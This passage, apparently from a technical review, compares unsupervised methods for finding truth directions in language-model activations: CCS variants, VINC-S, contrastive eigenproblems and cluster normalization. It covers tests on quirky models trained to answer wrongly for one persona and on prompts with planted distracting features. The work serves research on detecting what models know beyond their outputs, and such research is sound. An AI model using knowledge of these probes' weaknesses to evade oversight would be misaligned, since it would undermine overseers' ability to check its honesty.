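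They tested 16 models, from BERT-based models with 110 million parameters to Gemma 2 9B, and averaged ten training runs at each layer. Among the larger models' layers with at least 75% accuracy, the median Polar Consistency was 0.055 and the median Contradiction Index was 0.410. Outputting 0.5 for everything gives a Contradiction Index of 0.5, so 0.410 is not very impressive. If the "Yes" and "No" probabilities sum to one, a typical value of 0.41 corresponds to assigning a probability of about 0.71 to one statement and about 0.29 to its opposite. Instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy and lower values on both measures than their base versions. Encoders and decoders had similar medians, but results varied more across layers in decoders.

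Sadiekh and colleagues tested the effect of wording by comparing a dataset of 625 pairs built by negation with a mixed dataset of 622 pairs, some negated and some rephrased. On models with at least two billion parameters, Polar Consistency differed between the two datasets by an average of only 0.030, and the Contradiction Index by 0.073. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the measures much more, by 0.274 and 0.322. They conclude that the measures are robust to rephrasing and sensitive to real changes in meaning.

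The evidence for robustness to rephrasing is weaker than it appears from those numbers, because the mixed set contains negations and many pairs in the negation set are really rephrasings. For example, the negation set pairs "Women are not suited for leadership roles" with "Women excel in leadership roles".

The probes don't seem to be just detecting the word "not", which appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones. A classifier that used only that word would get about 53% accuracy. But the "ttt" test both removes the negation and makes the sentence ungrammatical. The results also depend on the string used, and a row of slashes causes especially large variation. A better control would reword the negation without changing its meaning, for instance by replacing "are not" with "aren't", and check that the probabilities stay the same.

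## Alternative losses and closed-form solutions

The CCS loss has two drawbacks. Its result depends on the random initialisation, and its confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not that variation is related to truth. Three groups have proposed replacements: the Midpoint-Displacement loss by Fry and colleagues, VINC-S by EleutherAI, and the contrastive eigenproblems of Schouten and Bloem. The three are closely related, though their formulas look quite different, and one setting of the Midpoint-Displacement loss is identical to one of Schouten and Bloem's methods.

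### Two numbers for each direction

Take a weight vector of length one and project both centred halves of every pair onto it. This gives two scores per pair, $s^+$ and $s^-$. Most of the methods below judge a direction by just two averages over the pairs, the mean square of the sum and the mean square of the difference:

$$\sigma_m^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(s^+ + s^-)^2\right], \qquad \sigma_d^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(s^+ - s^-)^2\right].$$

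The sum is small when the two scores cancel, which is what consistency requires. The difference is large when the two halves lie far apart. Consider a model with three directions of interest:

| Direction | $\sigma_m^2$ | $\sigma_d^2$ | What the scores look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4 | About 1 for one half and −1 for the other |
| B | 9 | 10 | Large, but nearly unrelated within a pair |
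| C | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Almost zero everywhere |

A is the direction we want. B could be something like writing style, which varies a lot but isn't opposite in the two halves, and C is a direction that the model barely uses. (Assume that the three are at right angles and their scores are uncorrelated, so that no mixture of them can beat the best one.)

CRC-TPC maximizes the difference, so it picks B. A method that only minimizes the sum picks C, because scores near zero always have a sum near zero. Only A has a sum that is small compared with its difference. CCS favors this property indirectly, because its confidence term penalizes C and its consistency term penalizes B.

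### The Midpoint-Displacement loss

Fry and colleagues started from a guess about what CCS is really optimizing. To give the two halves of a pair different probabilities, the probe needs different scores. But if both scores are large and have the same sign, they land on the same flat part of the sigmoid and the probabilities come out nearly equal. CCS should therefore look for large differences and small sums. Their loss makes this trade-off explicit:

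$$L_{\text{MD}} = (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 and the weight vector has a fixed length of one. The loss has no sigmoid and no bias. Here are its values in the example, where lower is better:

| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −10 | −0.0001 | B |
| 0.5 | −1.95 | −0.5 | 0 | A |
| 0.99 | 0.059 | 8.81 | 0.0001 | C |

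A has the lowest loss for any $\lambda$ between about 0.40 and 0.98. The upper limit exists because a direction has a lower loss than a dead one like C only if $\sigma_d^2/\sigma_m^2$ is greater than $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. For A, $\sigma_d^2/\sigma_m^2$ is 40, and $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ reaches 40 at $\lambda = 0.976$.

Fry and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ in two ways. In MD-CCS, they chose the value that made the probe most similar to 20 CCS probes. The chosen $\lambda$ was always at least 0.9 and usually above 0.97. The resulting probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS, compared with 0.78 between CCS probes from different seeds and 0.17 between CCS and PCA. These results are decent evidence that their guess about CCS is right, and they also suggest that CCS gives far more weight to small sums than to large differences.

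A $\lambda$ this close to 1 is risky when there are few training pairs. With 600 pairs, the centred sums span at most 599 dimensions. UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024, which leaves at least 425 dimensions in which every training pair's sum is exactly zero. Minimising a loss that mainly penalises large sums can therefore yield a direction that is perfectly consistent on the training pairs only because there are so few of them, and it may not be consistent on new questions.

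In the other version, MD-Acc, they chose the $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy on the training questions, using the labels. This is the version that beats CCS:

| Activations | CCS | MD-CCS | MD-Acc | PCA on differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6% | 69.0% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1% | 82.0% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| DeBERTa | 77.4% | 78.6% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
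| GPT-Neo | 55.1% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 57.4% |
| Mean | 71.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.1% |

Nearly all of the 4.5-point gain comes from four of the 20 combinations of dataset and activations: BoolQ with UnifiedQA's encoder (up 26 points), AG News and BoolQ with DeBERTa (up 33 and 15), and IMDB with GPT-Neo (up 14). In the first three, the search selected $\lambda = 0$, which turns the loss into plain PCA on the differences. In the fourth, it selected 0.1, which is close to PCA.

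So the labels mostly serve to decide when to switch from CCS to PCA. Taking the better of the two in each of the 20 cases would average 75.5%, practically the same as MD-Acc, though that figure is slightly inflated because the winner is picked on the test set. The exception is the UnifiedQA decoder, where the tuned values lie between 0.71 and 0.89 and MD-Acc beats PCA by more than six points, so penalizing the sum does help there.

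Fry and colleagues acknowledge that they currently need labels to tune a parameter in their loss. They suggest finding a value that transfers between datasets or tuning it on a few labelled examples. Their tuned values range from 0 to 0.99, so there is no obvious default. They also used all 600 training labels to tune this one parameter, and a supervised probe trained on the same labels averages 86.7%.

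They trained this loss for 1,000 epochs from ten random starts, just as for CCS, but none of that was necessary. The loss is a quadratic function of the weights:

$$L_{\text{MD}} = \theta^\top\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda\, v_i v_i^\top - (1-\lambda)\, u_i u_i^\top\right]\theta, \qquad |\theta| = 1,$$

where $v_i$ is the sum of the two centred activations in pair $i$ and $u_i$ is their difference. For any $\lambda$, the best direction is the eigenvector of the matrix in brackets with the lowest eigenvalue. A standard linear algebra routine finds it directly, with no seed or learning rate.

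### Losses that reward only the gap

Fry and colleagues also tried two losses that ignore the sum. Let $\mu$ be the average size of the difference between the two scores, ignoring its sign, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that size. The Mean Absolute loss is

$$L_{\text{MA}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mu + \lambda\,\sigma,$$

and the Square Mean Root loss replaces $\mu$ with the square root of $\sigma_d^2$. Both are supposed to favour a large gap that is about the same size for every pair. Anyone implementing them should be careful, because minimizing the formula as printed would shrink the gap instead. The first factor should presumably be $\lambda - 1$, as in the Midpoint-Displacement loss. The reported accuracies support this reading. On BoolQ with UnifiedQA's encoder, the second loss used $\lambda = 0$ and scored 79%, close to PCA's 78%, which is what you'd expect if it was maximizing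 the difference.

With $\lambda$ tuned on labels, the two losses averaged 73.6% and 72.6%. Both were higher than CCS and within about half a point of PCA, which needs no tuning.

*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) introduces a method called Glia, which drops the consistency term for a different reason. It passes the two scores of a pair through a softmax, a function that turns them into probabilities that always sum to one:

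$$p^+ = \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}} = \sigma(s^+ - s^-).$$

Consistency is now automatic, so the loss no longer needs a term to penalize inconsistency. This rules out some of the uninformative solutions, such as calling every text false. However, scores of 9 and 4 give exactly the same output as scores of 2.5 and −2.5, so the probe no longer has any basis for favoring A over B. Glia also adds an entropy term, presumably to discourage giving the same answer to every question, and an adjustable exponent on the confidence term. Glia still trains from several random starts, but selects among them by a confidence criterion instead of the lowest loss.

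A ranking version of CCS makes similar changes. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, train a probe to put items in order, such as countries by size. One of their losses asks for any two items to differ by at least a margin $m$, in either direction:

$$\min\{\max(0,\; p_A - p_B + m),\; \max(0,\; p_B - p_A + m)\}.$$

The consistency comes from applying one direction to every pair of items in a list. A loss based on triples of items did best on average over five runs. But the results still depend on the initial weights. The margin loss peaks where the two outputs are equal, and the initial weights determine which side of the peak each pair starts on. The method also leaves open which end of the ranking is the top, so Stoehr and colleagues count a completely reversed ranking as correct.

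### VINC-S: variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision

EleutherAI took the opposite route and started from CRC-TPC. The variance that this baseline maximizes already contains a confidence part and a consistency part, as Belrose's derivation showed. With $X^+$ and $X^-$ for the centred activations of the two halves, the split for a direction $w$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(w^\top(X^+ - X^-)\right) = w^\top\Big[\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(X^+) + \operatorname{Cov}(X^-)}_{A_{\text{conf}}}\;\underbrace{-\operatorname{Cov}(X^+, X^-) - \operatorname{Cov}(X^-, X^+)}_{A_{\text{cons}}}\Big]w.$$

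The second part is the negative covariance, which is large when a high score for "Yes" goes with a low score for "No". EleutherAI proposed giving the two parts separate weights and adding two more.

One addition is paraphrase invariance. If a direction tracks truth, rewording a statement shouldn't change its score much. The method scores several paraphrases of each statement and subtracts the average variance of those scores from the objective. The first two parts of the objective then use the average activation over the paraphrases instead of the activation for a single text.

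The other addition is an optional supervised term, for when some trusted labels exist. It rewards a larger squared distance between the average scores of true and false statements. On its own, it gives the difference-in-means direction, which runs from the average false activation to the average true one.

Altogether, VINC-S maximizes

$$J(w) = w^\top\left[\alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \eta A_{\text{sup}}\right]w, \qquad |w| = 1,$$

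where the four weights are zero or positive and $A_{\text{inv}}$ is minus the average covariance within the sets of paraphrases.

In the example, the variance part equals $(\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_m^2)/2$ and the negative-covariance part equals $(\sigma_d^2 - \sigma_m^2)/2$:

| Terms used | A | B | C | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance only | 2.05 | 9.5 | 0.0001 | B |
| Negative covariance only | 1.95 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
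| Both, equal weights (CRC-TPC) | 4 | 10 | 0.0001 | B |

With both terms present, the method chooses A only if negative covariance has more than five times the weight of variance. Adding a penalty for variance across paraphrases can also make it choose A. Suppose B tracks writing style, so its score changes when a statement is reworded, and its paraphrase variance is 7, compared with 0.2 for A. With equal weights on all three terms, A scores 3.8 and B scores 3, so the method picks A. The penalty only works against features that change with the wording. Paraphrases of a film review all have the same sentiment, so it can't stop a probe from learning sentiment.

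Without paraphrases or labels, VINC-S is the Midpoint-Displacement loss in another form. As long as $\gamma$ is at least as large as $\alpha$, the two methods pick the same direction when

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma - \alpha}{2\gamma}.$$

Equal weights correspond to $\lambda = 0$, and negative covariance alone corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$. VINC-S can't exceed $\lambda = 0.5$, so it never reaches the values above 0.9 where the Midpoint-Displacement loss behaves like CCS.

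### The eigenvector solution

Call the combined matrix in brackets $A_{\text{VINCS}}$. It is symmetric, so the best direction has a closed form, meaning that you can compute it directly instead of searching for it. To maximize $w^\top A_{\text{VINCS}}\, w$ while keeping the length of $w$ at one, write down the Lagrangian, which is the standard device for optimizing under a constraint:

$$\mathcal{L}(w, \mu) = w^\top A_{\text{VINCS}}\, w - \mu\,(w^\top w - 1).$$

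Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$2A_{\text{VINCS}}\,w - 2\mu w = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A_{\text{VINCS}}\,w = \mu w.$$

This is the definition of an eigenvector. Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ shows that the objective at each eigenvector equals its eigenvalue $\mu$, so the global maximum is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

"Largest" has to mean most positive here because this matrix, unlike a covariance matrix, can have negative eigenvalues, and some may be large in magnitude. For example, a direction for the topic of the question, which gives both halves of a pair almost the same score, could have $\sigma_m^2 = 40$ and $\sigma_d^2 = 2$, for a negative-covariance value of −19. Many numerical routines return the eigenvalue of largest magnitude by default, so they would pick the topic direction instead of A, whose value is only 1.95.

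The computation needs little time or memory. It depends on the data only through covariance matrices, which you can accumulate batch by batch without keeping all the activations, and Lanczos iteration finds the top eigenvector without computing the others. Laurito and colleagues list speed among the advantages of VINC, the unsupervised version.

### Results on the Quirky Models

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models, which answer truthfully for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Before training, they used LEACE to erase linearly readable information about which half of a pair and which paraphrase an activation came from. They chose the probes' sign with labelled examples.

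The following AUROCs are averages over all layers, with the paraphrases set in a standardized template:

| Method | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | Variance included, no negative covariance | 0.648 |
| Difference in means | Supervision only | 0.630 |
| CRC reporter | Variance and negative covariance equally | 0.611 |

EleutherAI calls a probe a "reporter". The best settings come from a sweep over many combinations of weights, so picking the top result probably overstates their performance slightly. Even so, they beat difference in means by less than 0.02. At the earliest informative layer, the choice of weights hardly mattered as long as the variance term was included. The scoring method, which averaged the difference between the two halves over paraphrases, had a large effect.

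EleutherAI describe the project's empirical side as "largely unsuccessful", because it provided no evidence that any method generalized predictably better. They found that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", and think it may be worth trying again with more capable models, which should treat paraphrases more consistently. One limitation is that the models were fine-tuned to answer at the end of the prompt, while the probes read the answer token after it.

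The closed-form method's algebra is correct and gives the same answer on every run, but the claim that the method generalizes better failed. The best settings leave out the negative covariance term, which EleutherAI found harmful when averaging over all layers. This is troubling for methods based on the idea that a statement and its negation should get opposite scores.

### Contrastive eigenproblems

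Schouten and Bloem arrived at a similar method by asking what CCS should optimize. Their ablations had convinced them that the sum should be small relative to the scores themselves. They place the centred activations of the two halves in matrices $X_+$ and $X_-$, with one row per pair, and form a sum matrix and a difference matrix:

$$S = X_+ + X_-, \qquad D = X_+ - X_-.$$

The sum matrix contains what the halves $X_+$ and $X_-$ have in common, and the difference matrix contains what changes between them. Each is compared with $X$, which stacks the rows of both halves. Along a good direction, the variance should be smaller than in $X$ when the halves are added and larger when they are subtracted.

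There are two natural ways to measure how much it grows or shrinks. Difference-Relative Contrast (DRC) subtracts one variance from the other:

$$\left(D^\top D - X^\top X\right)w = \mu w.$$

Ratio-Relative Contrast (RRC) divides them, which gives a generalized eigenproblem:

$$S^\top S\,w = \omega\, X^\top X\,w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \omega = \frac{w^\top S^\top S\,w}{w^\top X^\top X\,w} = \frac{2\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_d^2}.$$

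DRC wants the largest $\mu$ and RRC the smallest $\omega$. An $\omega$ of 0 means that the two scores always cancel, 1 means that they are uncorrelated, and 2 means that they are identical. In the example:

| Method | A | B | C | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, per pair | 1.95 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| RRC | 0.049 | 0.947 | 1 | A |

In DRC, expanding $D^\top D$ cancels $X^\top X$ and leaves only the cross terms, $-X_+^\top X_- - X_-^\top X_+$. This is EleutherAI's negative-covariance term, as Schouten and Bloem note in an appendix. It is also the Midpoint-Displacement loss at $\lambda = 0.5$ with the sign reversed, so DRC in effect uses a fixed value for the parameter that Fry and colleagues tuned on labels.

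Of the two, only RRC is truly relative. Suppose the model represents truth more faintly, so that A's averages are both a hundred times smaller, at 0.001 and 0.04. A's RRC value stays at 0.049, so RRC still picks A. A's DRC value falls to about 0.02, below B's 0.5, so DRC now picks B. DRC therefore keeps some of the bias towards high variance that Schouten and Bloem criticize in CCS.

But RRC works poorly when data are scarce. With 600 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, there are enough free weights that 599 independent directions give the two halves of every training pair exactly opposite scores. Each of these directions has an $\omega$ of exactly 0. Among the directions in which the training data vary, the eigenvalues are all either 0 or 2, so they can't be used to identify which direction tracks truth. A replicator would need more than 600 pairs, or would have to reduce the activations to their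 top principal components first.

Schouten and Bloem had also hoped to find two separate directions, one for classifying statements and one for shifting an activation so that the model treats a true statement as false. The best directions for these two tasks can differ when truth is correlated with another feature. In principle, the sum matrix identifies the first direction and the difference matrix identifies the second. But in both DRC and RRC, the two matrices have the same eigenvectors in opposite order, so neither method can separate the two directions.

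### Accuracy beside the seeds of CCS

The next table compares both methods with the minimum, median and maximum accuracy of 30 CCS seeds on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b.

| Dataset | CCS, answer token | DRC | RRC | CCS, full stop | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 / 92 / 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Translations | 99 / 99 / 99 | 98 | 98 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 | 99 |
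| Cities | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 / 98 / 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 / 94 / 94 | 94 | 94 | 92 / 93 / 93 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB reviews | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 / 88 / 89 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 84 / 86 / 87 | 84 | 86 | 48 / 93 / 94 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | 49 / 86 / 90 | 82 | 73 | 81 / 85 / 93 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | 51 / 55 / 68 | 53 | 52 | 47 / 47 / 52 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE | 46 / 50 / 61 | 50 | 50 | 45 / 57 / 68 | 58 | 56 |

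The eigenproblem solutions match CCS to within one or two percentage points when all CCS seeds agree, and usually fall in the middle of the seeds' range when the seeds disagree. DRC averages 83% on the answer token and 84% on the full stop, almost exactly the same as the median CCS seed.

On SNLI with the answer token, DRC is far better than the worst seed but slightly below the median. Giving up a few points to be sure of avoiding the bad run seems worthwhile for someone who has no labels to identify it.

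In Schouten and Bloem's results, DRC is on average barely better than CRC-TPC on the answer token but 15 points better on the full stop, where CRC-TPC finds high-variance directions like B on three datasets. This partly explains why EleutherAI, which read the answer token, saw no benefit from negative covariance. It doesn't explain why the term made results worse, and the two experiments also differ in their models, layers and scoring.

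### What the eigenvalues reveal about a dataset

Solving an eigenproblem gives a set of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two halves of the contrast pairs oppose each other along it. If the pairs differ in only one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. On datasets such as COPA and SNLI, the eigenvalues were closer together, which led Schouten and Bloem to link the disagreement between CCS seeds to pairs that differ in more than one way.

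This diagnostic needs no labels and can reveal a problem before you train anything. Identifying the features takes more work. To identify sentiment as the main feature in COPA, Schouten and Bloem read the pairs with the most extreme scores on the first eigenvector. In one pair, a scientist conducted an experiment and either fabricated her data (3.9) or validated her theory (−2.9). The pairs with scores near zero had no such emotional contrast. In one of these, pressing the gas pedal made either the car accelerate or its door open. Schouten and Bloem needed labels to confirm that the second eigenvector predicted the right answers.

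A single dominant eigenvalue is good evidence that the dataset isolates one feature, but that feature may not be truth. If the true option were always the pleasant one, sentiment and truth would share a direction, and there would still be a single dominant eigenvalue.

Schouten and Bloem also used the method to look for several features deliberately. They wrote each statement about a city in four versions, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and compared all six pairings. Three features each change in four of these pairings: whether the statement is true, whether it would be true without the "not", and whether it contains a "not". The first three eigenvectors on Llama-2-7b tracked these features in that order.

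### What a closed form removes and what it leaves

A closed-form method needs no random seeds or restarts, so users don't have to assume that the run with the lowest loss is the best one. Researchers have been slow to adopt such methods. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in model output, still trains CCS with the original loss, using AdamW and keeping the restart with the lowest loss. If the user doesn't specify a layer, it uses the last available one, which is a poor default for many decoder-only models.

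The probe can still vary with the sample of questions. If the top two eigenvalues are 2.00 and 1.95, a slightly different sample could swap their order, and the new probe direction would be orthogonal to the old one. Rerunning the method on the same data would not reveal this, so a replicator should recompute the eigenvectors on random subsets of the questions and check that the top direction stays about the same.

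Squared objectives are also sensitive to outliers, because a pair with a difference of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a pair with a difference of 1. The sigmoid in CCS limits this effect. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested whether long difference vectors dominate the result by rescaling them all to the same length. On four small Qwen and Llama models, the new top direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.966 with the old one, and the AUROC changed by no more than 0.016. So the problem seems minor, at least for simple factual statements.

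The sign remains undetermined. If $w$ is an eigenvector then so is $-w$, and both give the same value of the objective. Even the supervised term in VINC-S doesn't help, because it squares the distance between the true and false averages. Vicidomini proves a related fact about the differences: swapping the two halves of any pair reverses $u_i$ but leaves $u_i u_i^\top$ unchanged. You could scramble which statement in each pair counts as true, and the top direction would be the same. Labels are needed only for one choice of sign, although writing the pairs in the first place required knowing which statement was true. (The differences in that experiment run from false to true, so subtracting their mean, as ordinary PCA does, would delete much of the truth signal.)

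The more serious remaining problem is that the top direction of the differences can represent the wrong feature. Vicidomini built pairs by changing a content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and mixed in negated versions. The top direction had a cosine of 0.959 with what Vicidomini calls the polarity direction, and only 0.157 with the general direction of truth. The name "polarity" is a little misleading, because this direction separates statements by whether they would be true without the "not". Changing "star" to "planet" changes that whether or not the sentence is negated. Schouten and Bloem also included pairs in which only the "not" changes, which may be why the top direction in their results was truth.

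Quirky models are a harder test. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, CRC-TPC, which has no random start, and CCS both recovered 54% of the performance gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on everyone's questions, as they would have to be if you didn't know which answers to trust, CRC-TPC recovered 36% and CCS 15%.

To avoid relying on a single direction, Canavan and colleagues combined the first 128 or 256 principal components of the differences by a kind of vote, flipping the sign of each new component if it disagreed with the running majority. They also trained probes on a mixture of the CCS loss and a supervised loss from an easy dataset of number comparisons. When the model had to judge the accuracy of political claims, the ensembles of principal components were the only methods that didn't follow political leaning more closely than factual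 correctness. Neither approach was reliable across their other tests.

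## Cluster-based normalization and distracting features

A closed-form method returns the same direction every time, but that direction is useless if the strongest difference within the pairs is unrelated to truth. Cluster normalization is meant to prevent this by centring groups of similar pairs separately before training. Laurito and colleagues designed it in response to experiments in which Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant text to ordinary datasets. CCS and similar methods often classified the questions by that text instead of by truth.

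### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues started with ordinary contrast pairs from IMDB, in which "positive" or "negative" follows the film review. They then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

They scored every probe twice, once against the sentiment and once against the word. The second score is needed to distinguish a probe that detects the word perfectly from one that has learned nothing. Both get about 50% on sentiment, because the word has no connection with it.

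On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well without the extra word, but accuracy fell to about 50% for all of them when it was added. PCA and k-means instead predicted the word accurately, as did many of the 50 CCS probes. Results on BoolQ were similar, though accuracy was low there even without the word. On DBpedia, the right answer was more prominent in the activations than the word, so PCA and k-means still found the answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, but some of its CCS probes also learned the word.

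Ending a prompt with "Banana" is artificial, so the next experiment used a more plausible distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. On Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, a single mention of Alice's opinion made the probes predict it instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions, and the main test used five. Probing a different layer of Chinchilla didn't help.

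Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether two words match, because "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer. This explanation fits the results as well as the idea that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was implicit. The task was to pick the topic of a DBpedia passage, and the prompt began with worked examples in which Alice always answered wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test passages were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues set each probe's sign using only the other topics, so a probe that matched Alice's answers would score close to 0% on companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched her answers while doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

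### How a shared word gets into the difference

The banana result looks impossible at first because both texts in a pair end in the same word, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel that word's effect. A probe that only detected "Banana" would also give both texts the same probability, for a loss of at least 1 on every pair.

Laurito and colleagues explain the result by an interaction between the word and the answer. Suppose that the model represents the contrast between "positive" and "negative" slightly differently depending on which word follows. Write $a$ for the usual contrast, $r_j$ for the change that word $j$ makes to it, and $v$ for the part that depends on truth. The difference within a pair is then

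$$\phi^+ - \phi^- = a + r_j \pm v.$$

If the two words are equally common and the labels are balanced, the average difference is $a + \tfrac12(r_1 + r_2)$. Ordinary centring subtracts this, which leaves

$$\tilde\phi^+ - \tilde\phi^- = \pm\tfrac12(r_1 - r_2) \pm v.$$

The first sign depends on the word and the second on the right answer. The word's effect on the contrast remains after the word itself cancels. If both words changed the contrast by the same amount, no information about the word would leak.

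Take a direction along which the usual contrast is 10, the word contributes ±3 and truth contributes ±1:

| Word | Right answer | Raw difference | After whole-dataset centring | After centring within each word group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 12 | 2 | −1 |
| Shed | positive | 8 | −2 | 1 |
| Shed | negative | 6 | −4 | −1 |

Centring across the whole dataset subtracts 10 from everything, so the sign of the result depends only on the word. Centring within each group subtracts 13 from the Banana pairs and 7 from the Shed pairs, and the sign then gives the right answer about the review every time.

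In real activations, the word and truth may lie along different directions. The variance from the word is still 9 and the variance from truth is 1, so CRC-TPC picks the word's direction. CCS can reach a low loss along either direction, as the proofs on arbitrary features suggest, and the random initialization can affect which one it finds.

A model has an obvious reason to compute such a combination for Alice, because whether an answer agrees with an expert is useful for predicting text. It's much less clear why a model would do this for bananas. This question led Marks to run experiments, which appeared in 2024 in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two things is true.) Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained a "not", and read the activations at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B.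 After Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, a linear probe could no longer detect the "not" itself, but a probe trained with labels could still detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present.

Marks had set out to show that this wouldn't happen. But the effect may be weak in other settings. The combination appeared only from the sixth principal component onwards, and a commenter who combined a speaker's name with the sentiment of Amazon reviews got at most 75% accuracy on a different model. A weak combination can still matter for CCS because centring has removed the much stronger contrast between the answers.

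The feature that CCS is supposed to find has the same form as the leak. Which of the two texts is true depends on the combination of the answer and the review's sentiment, just as the leak depends on the combination of the answer and the word. A method for removing the leak has to be selective, because removing every such combination would also remove the truth feature.

### The algorithm

Cluster normalization works as follows.

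1. Collect the activations of every pair as for ordinary CCS.
2. Average the two activations in each pair, giving one vector per question.
3. Group these averages with HDBSCAN, using Euclidean distance and a minimum cluster size of 5.
4. Within each cluster, centre and scale the activations of the first answers, and do the same separately for the second answers.
5. Train any unsupervised probe on the result, such as CCS or CRC-TPC.
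6. Test on new questions with ordinary whole-dataset normalization.

For a pair in cluster $c$, step 4 is

$$\tilde\phi_i^+ = \frac{\phi_i^+ - \mu_c^+}{\sigma_c^+}, \qquad \tilde\phi_i^- = \frac{\phi_i^- - \mu_c^-}{\sigma_c^-},$$

where each mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ comes from that cluster alone.

HDBSCAN clusters points by finding dense regions. Unlike k-means, it doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, which suits this problem because the experimenter may not know what the distracting features are. It can also leave isolated points outside every cluster. A replicator has to decide whether to drop those pairs or normalize them as one group, and should report the choice. The small minimum cluster size can also add noise, because normalization divides each entry by its estimated standard deviation, which will typically be off by about a third in a cluster of only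 five pairs.

The last step is deliberate, because Laurito and colleagues want a probe that works on new questions, which might not belong to any of the training clusters. It also makes the test harder, because the test activations still contain the word's effect. In the table above, a probe would be trained on the last column and tested on the column before it, and its accuracy would drop from 100% to 50%. The method therefore helps only if some direction captures truth without much of the word's effect, and if training on the cleaned activations finds that direction.

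### Why average the pairs, and when that fails

Clustering the average of each pair's two activations can separate Banana from Shed without separating the pairs by which text is true. Both texts in a pair contain the same distracting word, so averaging preserves it. Each pair has one true and one false text, so the average should contain the same amount of the truth signal whichever text is true. Clustering the individual activations would be risky because a cluster might contain mostly true texts, and centring it would then remove part of that signal.

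The weakness is that the average also encodes the question. For a film review, that includes the sentiment, which determines the right answer. If HDBSCAN grouped the reviews by sentiment, every pair in a cluster would have the same right answer, and centring would remove the variance due to truth, which the probe needs. The label-imbalance problem can therefore recur within a cluster even if the whole dataset is balanced. A cluster in which 90% of the reviews are positive keeps only 36% of the variance due to truth.

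Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the cluster averages containing no information related to knowledge, and say that this seems to hold in practice. Their control experiments partly support this, since cluster normalization didn't lower the average accuracy across models on unmodified prompts, which had no planted feature to remove. Still, a dataset on another topic could behave differently. With a few hundred labelled questions, a replicator can count the right answers in each cluster and see whether any cluster is badly unbalanced.

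Some distracting features, such as sentiment in COPA, cancel in the average just as truth does, so clustering the averages offers no obvious way to separate pairs in which the true option is the pleasant one from pairs in which it isn't.

Another part of a distracting word's effect remains even if the clusters are perfect. The word may change how the model represents truth, as well as how it represents the contrast between the answers. Centring can't remove the change in how truth is represented, because its sign depends on which answer is right. If this change points in opposite directions for the two words, a probe that follows only the change will be right on the Banana questions and reversed on the Shed questions. Laurito and colleagues leave it in on purpose because they want to keep everything related to knowledge.

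### Results on Mistral-7B

Laurito and colleagues repeated the banana and Alice experiments on IMDB with Mistral-7B. They fit 50 probes per setting at layer 24, using a 70/30 split, and drew the two random words from a larger vocabulary. The table gives mean accuracy on sentiment.

| Experiment | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
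| Random words | CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | CRC-TPC | 68% | 69% | 85% |

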